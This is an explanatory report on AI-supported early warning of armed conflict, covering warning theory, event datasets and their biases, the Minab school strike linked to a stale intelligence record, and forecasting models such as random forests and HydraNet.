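# AI in early warning of conflict and crisis: pattern detection, transparency and the role of human analysts

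## What early warning systems do and who runs them

An early warning system for conflict gathers signs that a war, an attack or the collapse of a state may be coming, and warns people who can act on it. Governments, armed forces and aid agencies use these warnings to decide where to send diplomats, troops, money or food. For most of the twentieth century, analysts did this work by reading reports. Many operators now also use AI. Machine-learning models learn from records of past conflicts to estimate where violence will occur, and language models, which are trained on text, can read, summarise and draft reports. The need for warnings is not shrinking. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, more than in any other year since 1946.

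### Strategic warning and its neighbours

Strategic warning is notice of a threat early enough for leaders to prevent it or prepare for it. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, a paper for the CIA's school for analysts, Davis (2002) wrote that analysts must both recognize in time that a threat has changed in level or character and communicate this to officials, who can then reconsider how ready the country is.

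A strategic warning can leave the date of the attack open. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote a classified textbook on warning in the early 1970s. In its public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), she held that analysts can give strategic warning weeks or months ahead, once a large deployment is under way or an adversary has committed itself to force. She used "tactical warning" for warning that reaches a front-line commander or a radar crew when the attackers are already moving towards the target. Missile warning is tactical in this sense. Its crews have to decide within minutes whether a launch is real, and they have a history of false nuclear alarms. Davis used a slightly different definition, calling warning of any specific incident tactical. The distinction is blurred in practice. Grabo asked whether a warning on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours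 before Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical, and did not answer the question.

Target selection, in which a military staff chooses which objects or people to strike, has a different purpose from early warning but can use some of the same software. For example, a program that finds armoured columns in satellite images can support a warning or a strike list. But a warning analyst has to judge whether the columns are part of an exercise or an invasion, and a good record at recognising vehicles does not show that a program can distinguish the two.

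### Watching lists of indicators

An indicator is an observable sign, such as troop movement or rising food prices, that analysts think precedes a threat. US intelligence agencies began writing lists of indicators in about 1948 to watch for a Soviet attack. According to Grabo, the compilers drew on logic and precedent (any army must bring up supplies and issue an order to attack), their knowledge of the adversary's doctrine, and the adversary's actions in its last real crisis. The lists grew long, and one might replace "mobilization of manpower" with a dozen separate steps.

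Grabo helped to build this method, but she wrote that ticking off the items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a crisis with a full national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a list, and intelligence collectors will see only some of those. Timing is also hard to judge. The agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but most later gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May, then waited there for over three months, whereas all the preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

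She put more trust in a chronology. The analyst enters every odd development, rumour or reported plan under the date it happened, rather than the date it was reported, and looks for actions that began at about the same time. Few offices kept one, because it took so much work.

Software can take over that kind of labour, and some advocates think it can do more. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, argued that analysts no longer need to know in advance which indicators matter, because a model can search the data and identify the variables that drive a change in risk. This removes the compiler's guesswork, but it may not remove the problem Grabo found with the lists, that each crisis brings developments nobody had listed, since a model also learns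 its indicators from earlier crises.

### Signals and noise

The classic explanation of why governments miss attacks that look obvious afterwards comes from *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), a study of the Japanese attack in December 1941. The United States could read secret Japanese codes at the time, and Roberta Wohlstetter wrote that "never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy" (quoted in her Los Angeles Times obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). But the signals, such as decoded cables and ship movements, arrived among a mass of conflicting or false reports, which she called noise. Rivalry between the Army and the Navy, scattered collection and wishful thinking made the signals harder to pick out. Signals become clear only after the event, when everyone knows which disaster they pointed to.

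Roberta Wohlstetter's account in *Pearl Harbor* suggests that software could plausibly help, since collecting more information brings in more noise as well as more signals, and somebody has to sort them. In the book's foreword, Thomas Schelling instead saw the danger in "a poverty of expectations", where officials fix on a few familiar dangers and do not look for others.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) was more pessimistic. He argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent failures, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and most remedies cause new problems while they solve old ones. He blamed the major failures of attack warning mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The Korean War fits his view. Davis lists the 1950 attack on South Korea among the great failures to warn effectively, but Grabo reports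 that analysts who worked with indicators had forecast it correctly and that almost no one believed them.

Past warnings also affect whether leaders believe the next one. Warnings can fail as false alarms, when no event follows, or as misses, when an event comes without warning. According to Betts, the Israeli high command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, but no attack came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, so he lost the standing to challenge the intelligence officers and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right and war broke out.

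Warnings are also hard to score. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the good warning looks like a mistake. He also retells the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was "only wrong twice". Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, likewise objects to classifying each case as simply a success or a failure.

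If Betts is right, better pattern detection addresses the smaller part of the problem. It could still help when analysts overlook something, and it might give a leader better grounds for believing a warning. The second benefit depends on whether the leader has reason to trust the machine, and the current debate about AI starts with that question.

### Who runs AI-supported systems

Academic forecasters do the most visible work. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) jointly run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), led by the political scientist Håvard Hegre. PRIO's *VIEWS* page gives the project's start date as October 2019. Every month, VIEWS publishes forecasts, up to 36 months ahead, of deaths in conflicts that involve a state. The project remains active, as shown by PRIO's (2026) report to a UN-administered fund on People in Need, a 30-month, $700,000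 project. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which records violent events around the world, has its own alert system, CAST, which forecasts months ahead.

PRIO named Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria as the places where VIEWS projected the most battle deaths in 2026. All of them were already violent. Such a list can help an aid agency plan its budget, but it would not have surprised a foreign minister. Balakrishnan and colleagues report the same complaint from their interviews, that policymakers already know without a model that Niger, for example, is less stable than Denmark.

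The German government has been unusually open about its early warning work. Its Foreign Office built a data tool called PREVIEW. PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) described the ministry as having become a champion of data-driven conflict analysis, but cautioned that warning of a crisis does not in itself prevent it. PREVIEW later led to PLAIN, a wider data platform open to all 16 ministries, according to a presentation in eu-LISA's *Facilitate risk management through generative AI on Edge environment at scale* (2024).

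In a January 2020 background paper, the German defence ministry described a separate trial of IBM's Watson software on public internet data (BMVg, 2020). It planned to add classified material, such as military attachés' reports, later. It set a forecast horizon of six to 18 months, partly because the ministries need that long to agree on an assessment and a response. It also promised that AI would never take decisions, and left its specialists to judge whether, when or where a crisis would arise. By 2023 the ministry's strategy and operations staff was using a system, also called Preview, that tracked more than 60 indicators from open sources but had not yet merged them with classified reports.

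The Center for Crisis Early Warning, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, connects these groups. According to the programme of its *Symposium on Crisis Early Warning*, held in Berlin in September 2025, the center works mostly on statistical prediction of conflicts that involve states, and the political scientist Carlo Masala headed it at the time. Its parent institute, CISS, notes that the center was still taking part in research meetings in 2026.

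The Center for Crisis Early Warning's yearly symposium reports are useful because they come from people who build or use these tools and are open about the problems. At the 2024 meeting, small groups of officials, academics and country experts compared published forecasts with scenarios they had written themselves for Kosovo, India and the Central African Republic. *CCEW Symposium* (2024) reports that some participants distrusted the numbers and others found them hard to interpret. It also quotes a 2020 judgement by the foresight scholar Florence Gaub that forecasting models can reach 80 per cent accuracy but are better at predicting the continuation or spread of a war than the start of a new one. Gaub concluded that they were not yet fit to be a basis for decisions. That judgement predates the use of language models in this work and needs to be tested again, but new wars remain harder to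 predict than the course of existing ones.

The Foreign Office co-organised the 2025 symposium, which drew more than 120 people. Participants in one seminar noted that conflict datasets often overlook small or informal armed groups. Participants in another concluded that signs of cyber activity are rarely enough for a warning unless analysts check them against satellite images, intelligence reports or other sources.

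The European Union has used a conflict early warning system since 2012. It had recently updated the system when its research institute, the EUISS, published *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention* in January 2024. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that, as of April 2025, people still did most of the warning work in the US and British intelligence services and used AI tools only for particular purposes. The US military had used one such tool, Raven Sentry, to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan.

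### The advocates' case and the critics' demands

Advocates start from the weaknesses of unaided analysts, who, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues, work under time pressure, cling to settled views of how the world works, misjudge sources, and overlook data they do not know exists. Software can process far more text, imagery and movement data than people can, in many languages, and can monitor troop activity around the clock. It can also monitor countries that intelligence services usually neglect and flag unusual activity there so that a service can reassign its people. Above all, it may give governments more time, since even a slightly earlier alert can let them act first instead of reacting. In *How artificial intelligence can support peace*, Hegre (2025) argues on humanitarian grounds that reducing the suffering wars cause requires knowing where, when, why and how people fight them.

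Balakrishnan and colleagues think AI is most promising for tracking indicators of risk more accurately and for setting out possible outcomes straight after a shock. They compare this kind of warning to knowing where a forest is dry without knowing when someone will strike a match. In April 2025 they expected rapid change but found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They blamed scarce, inconsistent data and the difficulty of modelling individuals, from heads of state to the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

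The study's evidence is mostly interviews and a literature review. It relies on press accounts for its two success stories, Raven Sentry and the firm Rhombus Power's reported prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. So the case rests more on what the tools could do than on measured results. The point about neglected regions seems the weakest, because these are often the places where, by the study's own account, nobody may be collecting data.

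Critics demand that the models be open to examination, so that users can see how a forecast was produced and how uncertain it is. They also demand that the data be good enough to support the conclusions analysts draw from them, and that a human expert make the final assessment, which goes to a decision-maker under the expert's name.

Many supporters of the tools accept some version of all three. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) records calls for models that communicate their assumptions and uncertainties, for better datasets, and for human accountability. Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to treat a model's output as one data point among several and to know the sources and processing steps behind it. But they would also involve people later in the process to free staff for other work, which means human checks would have to catch any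 errors made in earlier steps. The disagreement is over how much openness, data quality and checking a warning needs, and how much time each takes.

### From data to decision

An AI-supported warning typically passes through six steps. Systems differ, and some leave out a step or combine two.

1. Collectors and coders turn news, images, official statistics and secret reports into data. Much of it is event data, records of who did what to whom, where and when. An event that no one reports never enters the system.
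2. A forecasting model compares the present with patterns in past data and produces a probability of violence or an expected number of deaths.
3. The operators choose an alarm threshold, the probability above which the system raises an alarm. A low threshold brings more false alarms, a high one more misses.
4. An analyst or a language model drafts an assessment, which puts the alarm into words, adds context and may sketch what could happen next. An error at this point can give a sound forecast the wrong meaning.
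5. A human expert checks the draft against other evidence, then changes, rejects or signs it. The check is worth little if the expert merely approves what the machine produced, or throws it out unread.
6. A commander, minister or aid official receives the signed warning and decides whether to act. In Grabo's words, "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker".

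## The data that warning systems use, and how they fail

A forecasting model learns from records of past violence, so errors in those records can affect its forecasts. Public systems rely most on event data, which provides both the history a model learns from and the outcomes it is built to predict. Many also use satellite images, economic and social statistics, and social media posts. Governments can add classified material, such as intercepted communications.

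### From a clash to a row in a dataset

Three event datasets are especially common in conflict research. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses human coders to record deadly violence from news stories and reports by human rights groups and other organisations. ACLED also relies on human coders but collects a wider range of events, including protests and riots. The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) uses software to code online news from around the world, without a person checking each record.

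In an invented example, a news agency reports on a Wednesday that fighters from a named rebel group attacked an army post near a border village the night before. An army spokesman says six soldiers died, while the rebels say they killed 15.

A UCDP coder first checks the report against a definition. An organised group must have used armed force against another organised group or against civilians, and at least one person must have died as a direct result. This clash qualifies, so the coder enters the two sides, the date, the village's coordinates and a code showing that the location is approximate. UCDP keeps a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths, so the coder might enter six as the best estimate and 15 as the high one. UCDP includes the row in the final yearly dataset only if fighting between the same two sides has killed at least 25 people in a calendar year.

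An ACLED coder would record a battle between the same sides on the same day, with a single death figure, usually the more cautious one. ACLED sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would have included the attack even if no one had died.

GDELT's software searches the text for an actor, an action and a target. Here it should find the rebels, the attack and the army, and assign a numerical code for fighting. It does not record deaths. If 40 outlets reprint the story, the software should merge the copies into one row with a high count of mentions. But if another outlet writes "militants kill troops", the software may create a second row for the same clash. It may also put the clash in the wrong country if two villages share a name.

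| | UCDP | ACLED | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | People | People | Software |
| Smallest event | One death, in a conflict that reaches 25 deaths in a year | No minimum | Any reported action |
| Death figures | Low, best and high | One | None |
| New data | Provisional monthly, final yearly | Weekly | Every 15 minutes |
| The invented clash | One row, best estimate six | One row, six deaths | One or more rows |

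These definitions affect what a model can forecast. Suppose that in one year, police in a country break up 20 protests and a small militia kills three people. ACLED would have more than 20 rows for the country, and UCDP's final dataset might have none. A model trained on UCDP data could rate the country as calm while a model trained on ACLED data shows rising unrest, and both could be right about what they measure. UCDP's threshold excludes a lot of minor and doubtful material, but it may also remove the low-level violence that comes before an onset, the start of violence in a place that was at peace.

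Late reports cause a different error by making recent violence look lower than it was. Journalists may reach a village weeks after a massacre, and investigators may establish the number of dead only months later. Coders then add rows with past dates or correct old ones. If a dataset eventually records 100 deaths for a typical month, but only 70 of them have reached it when the model runs, the latest month will look about 30 per cent calmer than the months before it. The model may then forecast a false decline. Developers can reduce this error by training the model on the data as it stood at the time, rather than on the corrected version.

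### When reporting doubles and violence does not

The number of recorded clashes depends on how many clashes happen and on what share of them someone reports:

recorded clashes = actual clashes × share reported

Suppose armed groups in a district clash 20 times every month. In January the district has few reporters and 30 per cent of the clashes reach the news, so a dataset built from news reports records six. In February an aid agency pays for more local reporters, the share rises to 60 per cent, and the dataset records 12. The number of recorded clashes has doubled, although the district is no more violent than before.

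A simple model that projects the latest trend would forecast 24 recorded clashes for March. If its operators had set the alarm at ten clashes, the February figure alone would trigger it. Checking the alarm against the same dataset would not expose the mistake, because the dataset shows more clashes in February than in January.

The reverse case is more dangerous. If the fighting doubles to 40 clashes a month but most reporters flee, the share reported might fall to 15 per cent. The dataset would again gain six rows (40 × 0.15), so the model would not detect the increase.

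Steady differences in coverage also distort comparisons between places. A district with eight clashes, 90 per cent of them reported, produces about seven rows, one more than the January count from the district with 20 clashes. If help is sent according to a model that ranks the two by recorded violence, it will go to the district with fewer clashes.

Something close to the first case happened in May 2014, after the abduction of schoolgirls from Chibok in Nigeria. The US news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to chart kidnappings in the country and said the problem was getting worse. Critics pointed out that the chart counted media reports rather than kidnappings, and the site published a correction.

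To check whether a jump in reported clashes reflects greater news coverage, analysts can count all the news from a district. If stories about football and the weather have doubled along with reports of clashes, coverage has probably grown. Analysts can also compare event data with a source that does not depend on reporters, such as satellite images of burned buildings. Neither check gives the true number of clashes, but either could lead an analyst to question a sudden jump.

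Hirblinger (2026) notes in *Preventing climate-change related conflict* that poor and conflict-affected areas often lack enough reliable local data to train a model. Developers therefore often produce estimates only for whole countries, which are of little help to someone deciding which district needs a mediator.

### Images, statistics, posts and secrets

Satellites can cover places that reporters cannot reach. They are particularly good at tracking slow physical changes, and Hirblinger gives drought and environmental degradation as examples of risk factors they can observe directly. The Water, Peace and Security partnership trained a model to forecast violence linked to water, using two decades of data on more than 80 environmental, economic and social variables. But data on rainfall and soil moisture leave out political causes of a water shortage, such as a government's decision to build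 a dam. For Lake Turkana in Kenya, the partnership combined rainfall data and ACLED's records of past violence with locally collected information on the state of water points.

Software also misidentifies objects in images. The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the US military, combines images and intelligence reports to help staff find targets. According to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may well have improved since then. An error rate that changes with the weather is a problem for a warning system, because a drop in detections during a cloudy month could look like a troop withdrawal.

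Economic and social statistics usually arrive late, and many are annual national figures. The same figure can also mean different things in different places. An April 2025 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the Turing Institute's CETaS centre gives the example of subsidies, where the price of subsidised bread matters more to stability in Egypt and oil matters more in Nigeria. A model that applied one rule to both countries could track the wrong price.

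Social media is much faster, but the study found that platforms which scan it mostly show users what is happening now, rather than what will happen next. The people who post are not a representative sample of the population. A government can also shut down the internet during a crisis, so a sudden drop in posts may mean that the situation has become worse.

Classified material could fill some of these gaps, but most public models have no access to it. Governments that have it often keep it in separate systems for legal and security reasons, so their own models may not receive it either.

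Officials who might use the forecasts know about many of these problems. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes a European Commission workshop in March 2025 and a survey of policymakers presented there. Most respondents regularly used quantitative data, but few used AI tools. They cited limited access to data and tools, a lack of training, and doubts about data quality. Workshop participants also discussed funding cuts and discontinued programmes. If a dataset closes, every model that depends on it lacks current data, however good the software is.

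### Deception and hidden intentions

The errors described so far are accidental, but an adversary can also plant false evidence. In 1973 Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, which made its preparations for the October attack look routine. A model trained on data from those months would have learned that troops massing at the canal usually go home, so it would have forecast a low risk of war just before the attack.

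Balakrishnan and colleagues regard detecting hidden, corrupted or "poisoned" data as a critical technical challenge. Poisoned data is material that someone has altered so that a model learns something false. It could be hard to detect even in a source the study itself suggests, which is dating-app data for mapping troop movements. The article it cites is about Ukraine and Russia using fake dating profiles to trick soldiers into revealing information. An army that knew its enemy was counting profiles could easily create fake ones to distort the count.

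Using several kinds of data makes deception harder, since an army that wants to fake a deployment must also fake its fuel deliveries and radio traffic. Several kinds of data help little if all the sources repeat the same planted story, and a model that counts each repetition as new evidence will give the story a higher probability than it should.

Evidence about what leaders intend may be missing altogether. An attack depends on a decision that a few people make in private, perhaps late and on impulse. The study found that even very good classified intelligence often does not reveal the decision, and that sudden or opportunistic choices leave little for a model to learn from. Participants at the Commission's workshop suggested tracking diplomatic tensions and military manoeuvres, and building models around particular actors. These indirect signs can show that a government is able to attack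 and is on bad terms with its neighbour, but both can be true for years without a war.

Balakrishnan and colleagues are more hopeful about collecting what they call mental model data, which covers the beliefs, biases, emotional responses and reasoning of leaders and groups. They write that "digital twins", or simulated copies of leaders, could come very close to a leader's thinking, but they offer no test of this. It also seems unlikely that any dataset could reveal a decision the leader has not yet made.

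### The three-phase proposal of SCSP and CETaS

Data on conflict is scarce, and the SCSP and CETaS study explains why by comparing conflict forecasting with weather forecasting. Weather forecasters have rich data, and even a rare event such as a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms. Wars are rarer, and their causes interact in less regular ways. Few organisations have collected conflict data with AI training in mind, and data on what keeps a country stable is especially scarce.

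The study concluded that a large project to repair the data would solve more of the technical problems than further AI research would. It proposed that the United States and Britain carry out the project together in three phases.

In the first phase, the two governments would agree on common standards, collect missing data in priority countries, and label past conflicts consistently. Each record would distinguish between lasting conditions (such as poverty), trends, triggers (such as a protest), and the tipping point at which a trigger leads to wider collapse. According to the study, most existing collections have at most hundreds of samples. The goal is to gather data on tens of thousands of cases of conflict and instability.

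The second phase would use this data in many smaller models. Companies might build models of whole regions from public sources, while agencies built narrower ones from secret material on particular groups or people. Analysts with the right clearances would compare the results. According to the study, the models would not have to be accurate at this stage, as long as they make an analyst think. One proposed test is whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Arab Spring from the information available beforehand. Testing only on famous surprises would not show how often the model raises false alarms, so the study's later suggestion of also testing on conflicts that never broke out is better.

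The third phase would combine everything in one simulation and run it thousands of times to explore how conflicts might start. It would add synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a computer, to the historical record. It would also need what the study calls a standard model of conflict, which could explain wars with something like the confidence physicists have about atoms.

The first two phases seem worthwhile even if the third never happens, since better records would also help analysts who use no AI. The target of tens of thousands of cases is harder to judge, because there have not been that many wars. Most of the cases would have to be riots, coups and local clashes, which may reveal little about why one state invades another. Synthetic data does not solve this problem, because a computer can generate examples only from what its builders know or its training data contains. The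 third phase therefore depends on a theory of war that nobody has yet produced.

The cost is also uncertain. The study was meant to include a full cost-benefit analysis, but there were too many unknowns. It gives a very rough range of $5,000 to $500,000 a year for a data licence, and compares the staffing effort to setting up US Space Command. AI models have become far more capable since April 2025, which weakens the study's account of what software can do. Its argument about data is less affected, because even a more capable model cannot count clashes that nobody recorded.

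### Data that exists but does not reach the software

Governments already hold some of the missing information. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examined two possible uses of AI decision-support systems in the US military. These systems gather and analyse information and suggest options to a human who decides. One system would plan ammunition deliveries to artillery units, and the other would help schedule air missions, which now takes 72 hours.

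In both cases the main obstacle was access to data, more than software. Delivery companies already use programs that solve similar scheduling problems, although the military would have to adapt them. But individual units hold much of the data these programs need, often in slides or home-made spreadsheets. The study gives the example of a planning tool that finds two available aircraft and pilots for a mission. Unless the squadron has shared its training records, the tool cannot determine whether the pilots are qualified to use the weapon, and someone has to ask.

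The study describes the barrier as mostly bureaucratic. Units worry that outsiders will misread their data or find mistakes in it. The Pentagon set out to improve data sharing 20 years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again ordered its departments to open up their data.

This supports the SCSP and CETaS argument only in part. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied what a military knows about its own trucks, pilots and ammunition, while a warning system mostly needs information about other people. They also found significant progress in sharing intelligence and surveillance data, but much less in sharing mundane supply and maintenance records. An intelligence service might therefore have fewer problems of this kind, though the evidence from Minab suggests that it can still have serious ones.

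### A stale record: the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. Press reports trace the strike to an outdated intelligence record. That record was used for targeting rather than early warning, but warning systems depend on records of the same kind.

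The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian military base. According to a New York Times report on the preliminary US investigation, quoted by FlowingData, officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

More recent commercial satellite images, from 2018, showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of US press reports. A US analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

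Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* (heise) cites reports that Maven adopted the wrong classification from the database. CCTV reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and a spokesperson quoted by CCTV said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

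Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, from March, blamed the failure on people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the site had probably been on a target list the US military had built up over decades, and that human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the last day or two before the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the Pentagon's unreleased review reportedly also cited cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

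These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, and some of their colleagues seem to have relied on software to catch the mistake. The software's maker says that was not its responsibility. If they did rely on it, their reliance on AI removed a chance to find the error, though it did not cause it.

Most of this comes from unnamed officials, and little is on the official record. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off on ordering the usual intelligence review. The same month, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

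A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile and fits the reports that a record was wrong. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

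A stale record would usually do damage more slowly in a warning system than in targeting, because a strike can depend on a single database entry, whereas a forecast normally draws on thousands. But if a database still places a brigade at its home barracks months after it has moved to the border, a model and an analyst may both rate the border as quieter than it is. An old entry looks the same as a new one unless the database also records where it came from and the date someone last checked it. With that date, software could at least list entries that nobody has checked for years, and a service could then assign an analyst or a satellite to recheck them.

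## How models turn past patterns into forecasts

Most conflict forecasting models follow the same basic procedure but differ in the mathematics they use to find patterns in past data. Two recent examples, one built from decision trees and the other from a deep neural network, show the main approaches.

### From a table of the past to a forecast

Developers begin by dividing the world into units of place and time. Many use the country-month, such as Mali in March 2024, because governments and aid agencies plan by country. Others use small grid cells, which can show that one border district is at risk while the rest of the country is calm. The most common grid has cells about 55 kilometres across at the equator. Africa and the Middle East contain 13,110 of them, or 157,320 cell-months a year. Almost all are peaceful. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) reports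 recorded deaths in fewer than 0.4 per cent of cells in an average month.

The next step is to choose the outcome, usually the number of deaths or whether anyone died, and a dataset that records it well. *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier and Gottwick, 2026) uses ACLED rather than UCDP to forecast communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria, because much of this violence is low-level.

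Developers then build features, the pieces of information a model can use to forecast. In an invented example, the row for one cell in March might show four deaths that month, 31 over the past year, 12 in neighbouring cells, a population of 80,000 and low rainfall. If the aim is to forecast six months ahead, developers add the deaths recorded in the same cell in September. The model learns from many such rows which combinations of March values tend to precede deaths in September. According to Mittermaier and Gottwick, selecting the data and making it consistent is often most of the work.

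To test the model, developers keep the latest years out of the training data and treat them as the future. They must also leave out any row whose outcome was not yet known at the time of the forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues, for example, forecast December 2018 using data up to October 2017. They could train only on rows up to August 2016, because the outcome 14 months after any later row was still unknown in October 2017.

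A model may forecast the probability of violence, the expected number of deaths, or a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible death toll. A distribution is more informative. An expected toll of two deaths could mean that a small clash is nearly certain or that there is a 1 per cent chance of a massacre with 200 dead, and an aid agency would prepare for these differently.

### Forests of decision trees

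A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) gives a small example, a tree trained on 56,005 country-months. Of these, 2,112 (3.8 per cent) came just before an outbreak of violence. The first question is whether recent newspaper coverage of the country contained little about international relations. Outbreaks followed in 4.1 per cent of cases with little such coverage and 1.9 per cent of cases with more. Further questions divide each group again, and the share of outbreaks in a case's final group becomes its forecast probability.

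A single decision tree can easily treat a coincidence in the training data as a pattern. A random forest reduces this risk by building hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of the rows, and averaging their predictions. Each question in a tree can use only a random subset of the features, which makes the trees less alike. Another method, boosting, builds the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

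The Center for Crisis Early Warning in Munich combined the two methods. Its model uses monthly data since 1990 on past violence, geography, natural resources, population, climate and, to some extent, the economy. It forecasts deaths in conflicts that involve a state, three to 14 months ahead, with a separate model for each month. The forecasts start at three months because the data arrives late.

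Each forecast takes two steps. One set of trees estimates the probability that anyone will die in the cell. A second set, trained only on cell-months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were violence. Mittermaier and colleagues separated the steps because the causes of an outbreak may differ from the causes of its intensity, and because errors in recording events differ from errors in counting the dead. The program combines the two results into 1,000 possible outcomes. If the first step gives a 4 per cent chance of violence, 40 of the 1,000 outcomes are death tolls from the second step and 960 are zeros.

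The team tested the model on each year from 2018 to 2023 and compared it with five simple rules. One rule predicts no deaths anywhere. The others build a forecast from a cell's latest month, its past 12 months, the past 12 months of the cell and its neighbours, or random months from the past 20 years. The main score measures how far the forecast distribution was from the actual death toll, so lower is better. The model beat all five rules on this score in every year, but by small margins. In 2018 it scored 0.1300, against 0.1443 for the best rule. In 2022, when a few extremely deadly cells dominated the score, it scored 1.1274, against 1.1311.

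Small margins are to be expected when nearly every cell is peaceful and easy to predict. To interpret them, the team simulated forecasts of known quality. Misplacing another tenth of the forecasts for violent cells worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. The actual model beat the best rule by an average of 0.007, and the team concluded that the improvement was real. Judged against the simulations, a lead of that size is equivalent to placing about three or four more violent cell-months correctly in every hundred, or somewhat more if the forecasts also contain other errors.

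The results by country are less clear. Across all countries, the model ranked fifth of six on the main score because it always assigns a small probability to violence, even in countries that stay peaceful. When Mittermaier and colleagues counted only countries and years with violence, the model ranked first. They argue that these cases matter most. But nobody knows in advance which countries will belong to that group, and leaving out the peaceful ones removes the penalty for wrongly predicting violence there.

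The model was also better at predicting where people would die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, close to the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of its simulations showed no deaths, but a significant number of people died. Elsewhere it assigned a higher risk to whole clusters of cells around active fighting, but violence occurred in only some of them. In live use, however, it ranked first among the grid-level entries in the VIEWS prediction challenge for July 2024 to June 2025.

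### A deep network trained on maps of violence

A deep neural network passes data through many layers of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the output is close to the known outcomes. Its developers don't have to decide in advance which features of past violence matter, such as the time since the last death. Von der Maase built one such network, HydraNet, at PRIO (*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, 2025).

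The paper compares the data to a film. Each frame is a map of one month, and the value of each pixel represents the deaths in one grid cell. Someone who had watched 100 frames could make a reasonable guess at the next one, because violence forms clusters and trends. HydraNet makes its guess in several stages:

1. Small filters move across the map and pick up local patterns, such as a violent cell with quiet neighbours. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, while direct links from the early layers preserve the detail of each cell.
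2. The network carries a short-term and a long-term memory from each month to the next. Training determines which information it keeps.
3. It produces six maps for the following month. They show the probability and the scale of three types of violence: fighting that involves a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians.
4. It then uses its own forecast as the input for the month after, and repeats this until it has forecast 36 months.
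5. It makes 128 forecasts, with random parts of the network switched off each time. The spread between them gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

HydraNet uses only data on past deaths. Because violent cells are rare, its training started mainly with patches of the map where people had died and gradually added calmer areas. The training data covered 1990 to 2015, and the test data covered 2016 to 2018.

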